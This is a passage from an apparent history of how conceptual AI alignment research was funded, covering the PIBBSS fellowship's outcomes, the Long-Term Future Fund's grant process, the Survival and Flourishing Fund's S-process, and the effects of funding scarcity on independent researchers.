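In its review of 2022, PIBBSS judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. It thought the fellowship had made a real difference to 12, many of whom had known little about AI risk beforehand. Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey, and eight rated mentoring at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The organisers were applying for money to run the fellowship again when they published these judgements.

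The same review compared types of project, which few funders of conceptual research have done. About half the projects dealt with agent foundations, complex systems, or brains and digital minds. Roughly half of these gained momentum, and they made progress more consistently than projects that tried to apply ideas from other sciences to present-day machine learning. PIBBSS attributed the difference to vocabulary. A decision theorist can talk to an agent-foundations researcher almost immediately, because both already ask what a rational agent would do. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about deep learning must first work out what in a neural network corresponds to selection or fitness, which nobody has explained well. Most of the applied projects that went well were run by fellows who already knew some machine learning.

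PIBBSS was less happy with how little the fellows had published. It suspected that academic habits had led some of them to wait until they had a paper instead of posting unfinished ideas on a forum. A reader of the review asked why it did not link to the research. The organisers replied that some teams had posted updates or submitted manuscripts, while others were still working, were worried about spreading hazardous information, or had only meant their work to inform their mentor's thinking. They offered a fuller report to evaluators who asked for one. The teams may all have had good reasons for not publishing, but outside donors had to take the organisers' word that the fellows had made progress.

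Ammann and Dušan Nešić ran the second fellowship with this complaint in mind. Fellows now wrote reports at the start, middle and end, setting out their goal and plan, how the work might reduce risk, and how it might fail. They also presented their projects at a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. *Retrospective* (Ammann and Nešić, 2024) reports that the typical fellow was now a late-stage doctoral student or a postdoc, with about three years more research experience than in 2022. Ammann and Nešić considered the output much better, and one mentor told them that the fellow had sent pages of useful mathematics and philosophy every week. Seventeen of the 18 fellows submitted written work.

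Some of the 2023 research was in agent foundations. Martín Soto worked on updateless decision-making, in which an agent follows whichever policy looked best before it learned its present circumstances. Such an agent keeps a promise because promising was a good policy, even if breaking the promise would now benefit it. Soto wanted to extend this to facts that an agent learns by calculation, which is harder because the agent has to choose a policy before it has done much thinking. He found an algorithm that has many of the properties he wanted but lacks some important ones, and he mapped which of the desired properties conflict.

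Another mentor reported learning a theorem about reflective stability from a fellow. An agent is reflectively stable if it would choose to keep its decision rule when able to rewrite it. The fellow had proved that a weak form of this property is equivalent to dynamic consistency, which roughly means that the agent carries out the plans it made earlier. The theorem's value for safety is as uncertain as that of the world-model theorem.

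By 2024 the fellows were even more senior, and PIBBSS reported more work that was ready to publish. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break a neural network's internal activity into separate features. He found that these features do not occur independently, although people had often assumed they did. One mentor called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs). Few mentors in agent foundations could rank a paper so precisely. Some fellows still did conceptual work. Magdalena Wache formalised a theory of causation between different levels of description, and Mateusz Bagiński tried to clarify what drives goal-directed thinking. In its plans for 2025, PIBBSS wrote that it needed a better balance between technical and theoretical projects,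 and called diversity of research directions its usual strength.

### Belief states and tort law

PIBBSS's best-known scientific result came from its affiliate programme, which supports researchers for longer than the summer. Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist who had worked at Stanford, joined as an affiliate and applied computational mechanics to language models. Computational mechanics is a theory from physics about how much an observer must remember about a process in order to predict it.

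Suppose, to take invented figures, that a machine is always in one of two hidden modes, A or B. At each step it prints a letter and then switches mode with probability 0.2. It prints *x* with probability 0.9 in mode A and 0.3 in mode B, and otherwise prints *y*. An observer who starts with even odds and sees an *x* should put the probability of mode A at 0.75, or 0.65 after allowing for a possible switch. A second *x* would raise the 0.65 to about 0.71, again allowing for a switch, while a *y* would lower it to about 0.33. This probability is the observer's belief state, and it contains everything in the past letters that helps to predict the next ones.

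With three hidden modes, a belief state is a point inside a triangle, and the points reached by all possible sequences of letters can form a fractal. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, only to predict the next letter in such sequences. A linear transformation of the network's internal activity reproduced the fractal, so the network had learned to track belief states although nobody had trained it to.

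Shai founded an organisation called Simplex to continue the research. PIBBSS had given him a salary and help with experiments. It credits its research director, Lucas Teixeira, a former research engineer at the AI company Conjecture, with greatly improving the quality and speed of Shai's experiments. PIBBSS also ran a hackathon on computational mechanics in June 2024, and Shai later took on students through another training programme. This is a strong outcome by the first section's tests, because the researcher stayed, an organisation formed around the idea, and new people took it up.

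But it is only partly an outcome for conceptual alignment research, because the mathematics came from physics and the alignment contribution was to test it on a neural network. The theory predicted a specific pattern, so an outsider could check for it. Like deceptive alignment, the idea stopped counting as conceptual once people could test it. Nobody has yet shown that tracking belief states in small networks will help people control large ones.

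Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law at Touro University and a fellow in 2023, wrote the best-known paper from the summer programme, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. A developer could not pay for the damage if its system caused an enormous disaster, so the threat of an ordinary lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Weil proposed strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if nobody proves negligence, and punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the larger disaster that might have happened.

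Suppose that conduct which causes 100 accidents small enough for a court to compensate also causes, on average, one $10 billion catastrophe that no developer could pay for. Adding $100 million to the damages in each smaller case would charge developers for the catastrophe in advance. These figures are invented, and a real court would struggle to estimate them.

The news site Vox covered the paper, and Weil joined PIBBSS's board. His proposal is about what the law should make developers pay for, so it is AI governance rather than conceptual alignment research. The fellowship's two most visible successes are therefore weak evidence of whether it was good at the kind of work funders find hardest to judge. Soto's decision theory is a better example of that work, but far fewer people can judge its quality.

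### Two thin years

Open Philanthropy gave $239,000 for the summer fellowship in March 2023. The grant aggregator Longterm Wiki, in *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)*, also lists $305,000 for a summer programme in January 2022. Open Philanthropy's next funding came in April 2025, when three grants totalling $1,686,290 were awarded, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, describes the research in the same words that Open Philanthropy used in 2023.

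In between, PIBBSS depended on smaller donors. The 2024 cohort was the smallest of the three, and the organisers cancelled the closing retreat to save money, a decision they later regretted. When they invited people to express interest in 2025, they could not yet open applications because they had no confirmed funding.

In 2024 PIBBSS asked for $3 million in donations on Manifund to fund 20 fellows and seven technical staff for 18 months. It described $1.2 million as the bare minimum for a year with ten fellows, and $5.1 million as the most it could use over two years. The appeal raised $51,000, about 4 per cent of the bare minimum, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS)*. That was enough for about eleven weeks of basic operations, which PIBBSS estimated at $20,000 a month.

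Nearly half of it came from Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a larger programme that places mostly junior researchers with established mentors. He gave $25,000 from the budget he could award as a Manifund regrantor. This was the minimum PIBBSS would accept, and he chose it to give other donors time to consider the appeal. He explained his reasoning at length.

He thought PIBBSS mainly supported basic research, some of it unlikely to succeed, which might matter a great deal if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected. He considered MATS's mix of basic and applied work the better strategy overall. But AI companies were already doing plenty of applied research, and he thought an extra dollar might do more good in basic research, which was more neglected.

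Kidd's other main argument was about people he called connectors, who link exploratory theory to experiments and occasionally start a new line of research. He thought they took 12 to 24 months to develop and that few employers were looking for them. MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and chose people to suit its mentors' existing projects, so he didn't expect it to produce many connectors. He cited Shai, Soto and Weil as evidence that PIBBSS could produce them. But the PIBBSS summer programme is barely longer than MATS, and of the three only Shai, as an affiliate, had the kind of extended support Kidd recommended.

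Kidd also had reservations. PIBBSS seemed to be moving towards mainstream interpretability, which might attract money, but he thought this would be a mistake because the field needed a home for strange ideas. He said he did not know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, and he thought PIBBSS could supply that expertise. This meant relying on the applicant's judgement, though he had not examined how it chose its fellows. He urged PIBBSS to publish its selection methods and invite criticism.

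Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship, replied to a copy of Kidd's comments. Von Stengel thought better theories of agency, minds and learning would be useful in many possible futures, including ones without a sudden explosion in AI capabilities, and that close contact with experiments helps develop such theories. Von Stengel mostly agreed with Kidd's reservations, and said that PIBBSS did not explain its selection and priorities very well and should. But von Stengel did not want PIBBSS's only critics to come from the AI safety community, because academics who pursue the same basic questions for other reasons would notice different faults.

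Another donor, Gavin Leech, who had once volunteered on PIBBSS's admissions team, wrote later that as far as he knew it usually had less than a year's runway, even though it was making long-term bets that would mostly fail. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was offering to match donations at the time. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, but $994,000 of that was a matching pledge, which PIBBSS could collect only as other people gave.

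The fund asks several recommenders how much they value each extra dollar to each applicant, and an algorithm then divides the money. That year it used three panels. The Freedom panel, which had three members, accounted for $1,002,000 of the PIBBSS recommendation. The six-member main panel recommended $12,000, and the third panel recommended nothing. The panels had different concerns and budgets, so the gap does not measure disagreement about PIBBSS alone. Still, nearly all the money offered to PIBBSS depended on the support of two or three people.

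### Why the fellows turned to interpretability

Kidd's worry has some support in the project lists, where the share of work on current machine learning roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024. PIBBSS could reasonably describe this as progress. It had learned in 2022 that ideas from other sciences transfer best when the fellow knows some machine learning, and had set out to teach more. Shai's result then showed how much a mature theory could gain from a well-chosen experiment. In its Manifund appeal, PIBBSS said it agreed with theoretical groups such as MIRI and ARC that safety needs new concepts, but expected experiments to help more in finding them. It also criticised interpretability researchers for not trying hard enough to prove themselves wrong, which suggests it wasn't only trying to fit in with them.

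But it is hard to attribute the change entirely to maturing ideas, because according to the 2022 review, conceptual projects had done better than applied ones that year. An organisation that followed only this evidence would have taken on more conceptual projects, or at least kept the proportion steady. Instead, PIBBSS asked fellows for more visible results, and the most visible ones then came from people working on neural networks. Kidd observed that the large funders were moving away from basic research during the same period, and PIBBSS was short of money.

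Other changes could have caused the shift without pressure from donors. Senior academics need publications, and a paper about a language model is easier to publish than a new account of agency. In 2024 the fellows worked in a shared London office full of AI safety researchers, whose interests they may have picked up. There were only 12 fellows, so if three or four had chosen different projects, most of the shift would have disappeared.

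The documents do not show any donor asking PIBBSS for more interpretability work. Open Philanthropy classed its 2025 grants as building the community of people who work on catastrophic risks, so it may have cared more about who entered the field than about what they studied first. The one clear case of money influencing the topics concerned cooperation between AI systems. Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes its support for a track on this subject within the fellowship. PIBBSS reserved up to six places for the track in 2025 and thanked the foundation for making it possible. The most likely explanation for the drift towards interpretability is that PIBBSS had good scientific reasons to do more experiments, and that demands for visible output made it easier to act on those reasons than on the evidence in favour of theory.

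### After the three months

A twelve-week fellowship gives a researcher time to choose a problem and perhaps prove a first result, but it does not by itself meet the test of two years' continued work. Most PIBBSS fellows have had an academic career to return to, which gives them an income but may also take them back to their old subject. PIBBSS names alumni who went to Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, and several who continued their projects. One project from 2022, on how an artificial agent might learn throughout its life, appeared at a cognitive science conference in 2024. But this list of successes does not cover the whole cohort, so nobody outside PIBBSS can use it to work out what fraction of fellows were still doing alignment research two years later.

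PIBBSS started its affiliate programme in January 2024 for people who could already direct their own research. According to PrincInt's *Affiliate Program*, affiliates receive $6,000 to $10,000 a month for 6 to 12 months, plus quarterly retreats and help with engineering. This suits conceptual research much better than a summer does, and it produced Simplex. It also costs more per person, at about $50,000 for six months. PIBBSS supported only about six affiliates at a time, and in January 2025 it told its Manifund donors that it would spend extra money on fellows before affiliates. The programme is not actively enrolling anyone now, according to its page.

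A newer scheme tried to address what fellows do after a fellowship ends by making the next grant application its main product. In early 2026 PIBBSS and Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, brought mathematicians and physicists to London for six weeks and paid them $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority. PIBBSS and Iliad (2025) wrote in the call for applicants that each resident would leave with a full research proposal. Iliad would then help them submit it to funders such as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Security Institute, to secure another 6 to 24 months of funding.

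The call listed 35 possible topics and marked more than half as more developed. These included computational mechanics, training dynamics and the heuristic arguments that ARC had been pursuing. Most of the classic questions of agent foundations were unmarked, including embedded agency, rational preferences, and how an agent could safely delegate to a successor. Residents could choose those topics, but they would have had less existing work to build on and only six weeks to persuade a funder.

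Iliad replaced its six-week residency with two programs. *Announcing* describes them as a month-long course in the main areas of alignment, including agent foundations, and a mentored fellowship that gives researchers three months to produce something substantial. Iliad ran the summer 2026 fellowship with PrincInt. A later notice, also titled *Announcing* (2026), offered autumn fellows $6,000 a month for travel and housing, and said that Iliad would choose applicants for its courses and fellowship by their estimated mathematical strength. Mathematical strength is much easier to assess than a research direction, but a strong mathematician can still spend years on the wrong question.

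### Two programmes with narrower aims

In 2022 Conjecture, the London company where Teixeira had worked, ran a more radical programme called Refine, a three-month incubator led by Adam Shimi. It was for people who wanted to develop their own conceptual alignment ideas, as different as possible from existing agendas. PIBBSS connected its fellows to existing research through mentors, but Refine's participants were supposed to start something new, so funders had even less to compare their work with.

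Refine, an incubator meant to create independent research agendas, had a single cohort of five. Its influence is easier to trace through people's later careers than through research results. One participant, Tamsin Leake, founded Orthogonal, a small agent-foundations group to which the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $55,000 in July 2023. Another, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, became director of strategy at Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training. PIBBSS, another fellowship, credits him with bringing the mathematician Daniel Murfet into AI safety, which led to that line of research. Gietelink Oldenziel also joined PIBBSS's board, and Teixeira, who had helped to run Refine, took charge of research there.

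The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran a fellowship only for academic philosophers. It brought them there for seven months in 2023, more than twice as long as a PIBBSS summer. Two of the fellows, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argued that AI agents built around language models might be safer than other kinds because their plans are written in ordinary language that people can read.

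Elliott Thornley, who won an AI Alignment Award for his work on the shutdown problem, was also a fellow. In February 2023 he published *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay criticising a common argument in agent foundations. The argument is that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximising a single measure of value, because otherwise it would make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Thornley replied that no theorem proves this, since an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid such choices by following a suitable rule.

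This mattered for Thornley's shutdown proposal, which relies on agents keeping such a gap. If the old argument were sound, capable agents would tend to lose it. The fellowship therefore paid for a step towards that proposal, but his university post and prize supported the same work, so nobody can say how much of it was due to the fellowship.

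## Grants to independent researchers and how they are awarded

A fellow who wants to continue a conceptual project but has no university post to return to can apply for a personal grant. Independent researchers live on such grants or on donations, and no employer directs their research. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of the EA Funds platform, was among the first funders to make such grants and was one of the main places to apply for nine years. According to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each, by August 2026, when its managers announced that it would close.

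### From application to payment

The Long-Term Future Fund at first considered applications three times a year, roughly 50 at a time. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) announced that people could apply at any time and that grantees could opt out of public reports. Applicants described a project and proposed a budget. The fund's managers wanted evidence that the applicant could do the work, which might come from earlier research, credentials or a remarkable application.

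Two of the managers, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023), described how the fund made decisions at the time. One manager, called the principal investigator, assessed the application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average score exceeded a threshold. This threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by the summer of 2023. Managers took less care over the exact score when an application was clearly above or below the threshold.

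In practice, very few people looked at each application. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that managers generally gave it 3 to 10 hours a week alongside other jobs. She said the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". It received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020, compared with 878 applications and 263 grants in the year to March 2023. By then a single manager usually evaluated an application before Bergal checked it, so the average score could be the opinion of one or two people.

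Managers commonly aimed to set stipends at about 70 per cent of what they estimated the applicant would earn for similar work in industry. For a hypothetical industry salary of $150,000, a six-month stipend would be about $52,500. Oliver Habryka, one of the longest-serving managers, explained that a lower rate would drive talented people into industry, but full pay might attract people who expected little supervision and hoped to get away without much visible progress. He also thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance and administration.

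Grants in the year to March 2023 averaged $34,600. Research stipends usually lasted between three months and a year, and six months was especially common. A researcher who wanted more time had to apply again.

### What managers wrote about theory

The LTFF's published reasons for some grants show how its managers decided when they could not judge the research themselves. In April 2023 it awarded Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. Kosoy had set out her mathematical agenda in a prize-winning essay in 2018. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, wrote that he had engaged relatively little with her central agenda and had not found anyone who could explain it to him in a straightforward way (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023).

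Habryka relied on positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to online discussions, which seemed to him to show a deep understanding of alignment. He guessed that her research would expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, but he had little confidence in this prediction because he was deferring so heavily to other people. He did not say who the referees were or how they had formed their views, so their errors may not have been independent.

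Alexander Turner's grants were made for a different reason, since Habryka understood the research and disagreed with much of it. He had never been excited by Turner's attempts to formalise when AI systems would seek power, or much by shard theory, which holds roughly that training gives a system many context-dependent drives instead of one overall goal. Yet he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he considered fruitless. Habryka argued that it was more important to reward work that showed he was partly wrong than work whose effects he could already predict.

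EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) gives the fund manager Adam Gleave's case for granting $60,000 for a year to Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate in distributed computing. Gleave wrote that he applied a fairly high bar to long-term independent research because people find it hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi's doctorate reassured him, as did an hour a week of informal mentoring from Evan Hubinger of MIRI and Shimi's search for a permanent job. Shimi planned to formalise what it means for a system to be directed at a goal. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition everyone accepted, but thought the attempt would expose hidden assumptions. His main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations.

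The same round included $35,000 for John Wentworth, whose natural abstraction hypothesis holds roughly that very different minds will learn many of the same high-level concepts. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one did not vote. Unlike most theorists, Wentworth had both a large body of work that other alignment researchers already used and a proposal to build tools to test an empirical claim.

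Several people who received LTFF grants for conceptual work have appeared earlier in this history:

| Recipient | Grant | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Shimi | $60,000 in 2021 | Led the Refine incubator in 2022 |
| Magdalena Wache | $62,040 in October 2022 | PIBBSS fellow in 2024 |
| Alex Altair | $8,000 in February 2023 | Still looking for his theory in 2025 |
| Tamsin Leake | $30,000 in February 2023 | Founded Orthogonal |
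| Mateusz Bagiński | $14,136 in April 2023 | PIBBSS fellow in 2024 |

All five continued their work for at least a year or so. But a list like this would omit people who left the field, so it cannot show how often the grants succeeded.

Conceptual alignment research received a small part of the money. The LTFF's list for January 2022 to April 2023 contains about $10 million in grants. Judging only by the one-line descriptions, 18 of the grants were clearly for conceptual work, and these came to about $680,000, or 7 per cent of the total. Including nine borderline grants, one of them Turner's largest, would raise the share to about 14 per cent. Wentworth and Kosoy together received two-fifths of the $680,000.

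### The S-process

The LTFF's managers averaged their scores, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method designed to give more weight to a single enthusiastic recommender. In the S-process (short for "simulation process"), each recommender draws a curve for every applicant. The curve shows the value of each additional dollar, which falls until the applicant could not usefully spend more.

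Suppose a recommender controls $150,000 and is considering two applicants, A and B. The recommender values the first dollar to A at 10 points, falling steadily to zero at $200,000, and the first dollar to B at 6 points, falling steadily to zero at $300,000. The algorithm gives each successive dollar to the applicant for whom the recommender values it more. A receives the first $80,000, at which point another dollar to A is worth 6 points, the same as the first dollar to B. The algorithm then divides the remaining $70,000 so that the next dollar is worth the same to either applicant. A ends with $100,000 and B with $50,000, and one more dollar to either would be worth 5 points. If somebody else has already given A money, the recommender's first dollar to A is worth less, so more goes to B.

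The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much they value each dollar they let a given recommender direct. According to the fund's account, quoted in the forum notice *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, recommenders then adjust their curves as they discuss the applications, and everyone can simulate what would happen if the funders trusted different people. Funders can then make final changes. They may also make grants that the process did not endorse, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. The announcement also says that the method should favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that excite every recommender.

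A simplified example shows the difference from averaging. Three judges have $60,000 to award, and projects X and Y could each use all of it. The scores stand for the good done per dollar.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Project Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

If the judges average their scores, Y receives the whole $60,000. If each judge controls a third of the budget, the first judge gives $20,000 to X and the other two give a total of $40,000 to Y. X's $20,000 would fund four months of research by a theorist who can live on $5,000 a month.

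Whether splitting the budget is worthwhile depends on how often the first judge is right. Suppose Y is certainly worth 5, and X is worth either 9, as the first judge believes, or 2, as the others do. If the first judge is right, splitting the budget raises the average value of a dollar from 5 to 6.3. If the first judge is wrong, it lowers the average to 4. Splitting the budget and funding only Y do equally well if the first judge is right three times in seven, or about 43 per cent of the time.

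The enthusiast may well be right less often than that. If each judge has a 5 per cent chance of badly overrating any weak project, about 14 per cent of weak projects will have a mistaken champion among three judges, and about 40 per cent will among ten, although each champion then controls less money. The problem is worse in conceptual research, because judges make large errors and later results seldom reveal them. But the same uncertainty gives the majority less reason to be confident, and a brilliant theory that only one judge understands would get the same scores as X.

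Some bad grants also do harm beyond wasting money. If judges simply split the budget, the others cannot stop an enthusiast from funding a project they think is harmful, whereas if scores are averaged, a -5 would pull the project's average down. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a sister fund of the LTFF that scores applications in the same way, tries to screen out grants with a high chance of serious harm. Its *Our grantmaking process* gives as examples research that could speed up AI progress and work that makes dangerous systems look safe.

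### Regranting and Lightspeed Grants

Regranting gives individual judgment more weight than the S-process does, because a regrantor can award money without convincing anyone else. The FTX Future Fund used regranting in 2022, and Manifund has used it since. Ryan Kidd, for example, gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund without needing a committee to agree with him about the value of speculative research.

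Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. In February 2022 the LTFF gave Manifold's three founders $200,000 for four months' work. Linch Zhang, who evaluated the grant, later welcomed the team's experiments with regranting because he thought existing grantmaking was unlikely to be close to the best possible. Bergal suggested that the LTFF might become a collection of independent regrantors. This would have removed the chair as a bottleneck, but it would also have removed the second opinion on each grant.

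A regrantor can find researchers who would never apply to a fund, or who write poor proposals. But regrantors mostly know people in their own circles, and an outsider who knows none of them may have a better chance with an open application form. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a fast alternative to the S-process called Speculation Grants, which had a budget of $16 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

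Lightspeed Grants, which ran in 2023, applied the S-process to an open round, so strangers could apply and a single evaluator could back an unusual project. But it opened just as money became scarce, and Wentworth heard that far more applicants had passed a basic test of promise than it could fund.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund had a lot of money and was willing to take risks. According to one commenter on Wentworth's post about the shortage, some projects received money they should not have had, but others that deserved support got started after failing to get funding elsewhere because their founders lacked connections or wrote bad proposals. The commenter added that the promise of further money encouraged people to join the field.

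The FTX exchange collapsed in November 2022. According to the same commenter, some grantees never received money the fund had promised them. Some organisations that had received their grants were afraid to spend them, because bankruptcy administrators can try to recover payments made before the bankruptcy. Other funders covered part of the loss. This is one person's recollection, and does not show how many conceptual researchers lost grants or how many gave up research as a result.

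The effect on the LTFF is better documented. Bergal wrote that the collapse brought more applications and made each decision harder, because there was less money elsewhere and a rejection mattered more. At least one manager was overwhelmed by work the collapse created. The fund raised its threshold for grants at the end of 2022, and calculated that the new threshold would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants it made earlier that year.

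Applications to the LTFF rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The fund spent about $1 million a month that spring, and on 3 July 2023 it had about $993,000 left. It had put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that met its standard. It hoped to raise at least $10 million for the following year.

The LTFF was meant to offer researchers an independent second chance at funding, but Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, provided about 45 per cent of its money in 2022. Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the fund. The LTFF was trying to reduce this dependence, and for six months Open Philanthropy replaced its direct support with a promise to give $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

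To show donors what their money would buy, Zhang and Parikh made up grants based on real applications and ranked them by how much the fund would need to raise in six months to afford them. Even if it raised only $100,000, the fund would pay a year's stipend to a highly recommended graduate in theoretical computer science to look for new ways that advanced models could fail. It would need to raise about $7.5 million before giving $85,000 to a computer scientist who wanted to move into agent foundations. That person had spent an earlier grant learning about machine-learning safety "without substantial results". The ranking therefore suggests that when money is short, people with little to show for their last grant will be among the first to lose out, but it does not show that managers disliked agent foundations.

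### Was money the limit?

Wentworth, then living on an LTFF grant, brought the shortage to wider attention in July 2023 with *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023). Grantmakers had told him for years that they had more money than promising people to fund, and he wrote that this had reversed within a month or two. He concluded that donors who had held back should now give, that grants for training newcomers made much less sense for the moment, and that applicants might improve their chances by asking for less. He was not a grantmaker and said his evidence was mostly word of mouth.

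The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) confirmed that it could use more money. An employee of FAR, an alignment research organisation, agreed that funding was short but said grantees were partly responsible. The employee said they had grown used to spending freely and could save money on offices and cloud computing, and by not keeping funds in bank accounts that paid no interest.

Another reader had heard a different explanation from Open Philanthropy staff, who said that they had too few qualified grantmakers to give money away fast enough. A commenter supported this with figures for AI safety grants in 2022:

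| | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Total | over $70 million | about $5 million |
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Average grant | about $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

A funder with few staff will prefer large grants if they take about as much work to evaluate as small ones. One commenter suggested that an established organisation might get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the LTFF. Another reader objected that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its standard for grants because there was less money overall, suggesting that it was short of money rather than staff time.

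Independent theorists had trouble getting grants both because money was short and because funders lacked the capacity to evaluate small applications. The Long-Term Future Fund was nearly out of money, and its evaluators were overworked. Open Philanthropy had much more money but made few grants small enough for one person, and it was the funder least equipped to consider a $40,000 application.

### From scarcity to a new surplus

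In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced a fixed round for early 2025 and promised decisions within six weeks of the deadline (Long-Term Future Fund, 2024). By February the fund was warning applicants on its application page that it could not make grants ending after 31 August 2025. Someone funded in March could therefore plan less than six months ahead. Supporters still thought the fund filled a gap. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten years of one person's work, and cited the fund's willingness to support "weirder" projects as a reason to keep it going.

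The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that they had other work they considered more valuable, and that other funders now made many of the same kinds of grant. He added that grants to individuals could create legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for EA Funds, and that he had adjusted what he would consider funding to suit the charity. The managers planned to spend three-quarters of the remaining money, about $3.7 million in total, on existing applicants and other projects, and to give the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

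The successor fund accepts applications from individuals at any time and has promised to respond quickly. Its grants will typically be below $150,000. But it says the field lacks organisations, and it wants to help people found them. It lists technical safety and governance as its main subjects and does not mention conceptual research. A theorist who wants to work alone for two years can apply, but the fund was not designed around such applicants.

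Habryka started Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-process and expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. Its funders include Tallinn and Moskovitz, and it accepts applications from individuals. The LTFF sent it almost all of its waiting applications, with the applicants' consent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own 2025 round directed about $29 million to AI work. Neither it nor Lightcone Commons has a published figure for conceptual research, so the LTFF's 7 to 14 per cent in 2022 and 2023 cannot be compared with a current figure.

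By 2025 some grantmakers expected far more money than they could spend well. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) predicted that billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon be available for safety. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* then revived the argument of 2023 in a new form, maintaining that a shortage of people to investigate grants was leaving millions of dollars unspent. One reader replied that organisations often complained of a staff shortage and then rejected thousands of capable applicants. The reader could also name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million, which a busy funder could approve much faster than hundreds of grants to individuals.

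### Living from grant to grant

Bergal reported that the LTFF's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited very long. Someone on a six-month grant who allowed 54 days for a decision would have to reapply after about four months, with only those months' results to describe. Altair had worked for more than three years without a theory ready to check, so any four months of his work could easily have seemed to show no progress.

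Late decisions also make planning difficult. One person who applied in April 2023 emailed the LTFF twice over the next four months and got no reply. The fund apologised only after the applicant described this in public comments. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame for the fund's unreliability and changed the application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadlines. No one knows how much research time independent researchers lose to applications, but those who follow her advice to apply to several funders at once will lose more.

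Gleave's concern about isolation was common among the managers. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated a six-month grant for interpretability research in 2023, advised the applicant to seek a job first because he thought people were generally more productive in an organisation. He funded the research partly because such jobs were hard to get. People often did independent research when nobody had hired them, so comparing their output with that of employed researchers would not show how much harm isolation does.

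Researchers also received little feedback on their work. The LTFF stopped requiring detailed public write-ups as applications grew, and Bergal defended this as a way to make more good grants. The fund itself learned little about which of its judgements had been right. When a reader asked in 2023 how many recipients of training grants were doing useful work several years later, a manager said that the fund had only informal internal assessments but was planning evaluations with outside groups.

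There is some indirect evidence of pressure to produce legible work. Habryka regretted the academic style of Turner's papers on power-seeking, which had led readers to overestimate their results, and he had often seen the same problem in research meant to make the field look respectable. Turner seemed to share the regret. But the formal style could have come from his university training as easily as from his funders. The LTFF was also willing to support Kosoy based on references, so some researchers could win renewal without producing anything their grantmaker understood.

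Turner's record is the best evidence that grants can give researchers freedom. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) awarded him $30,000 for a thesis on "Limited Agent Foundations". He received $30,000 in each of the next two years and $31,500 in 2022, followed by $115,411 for a team of five and $220,000 for another year of his own research in 2023. In that time he moved from theorems to steering vectors, which researchers add to a network's internal activity to change its behaviour. His main evaluator disagreed with most of his choices but kept funding them, which an employer with a research agenda might not have done.

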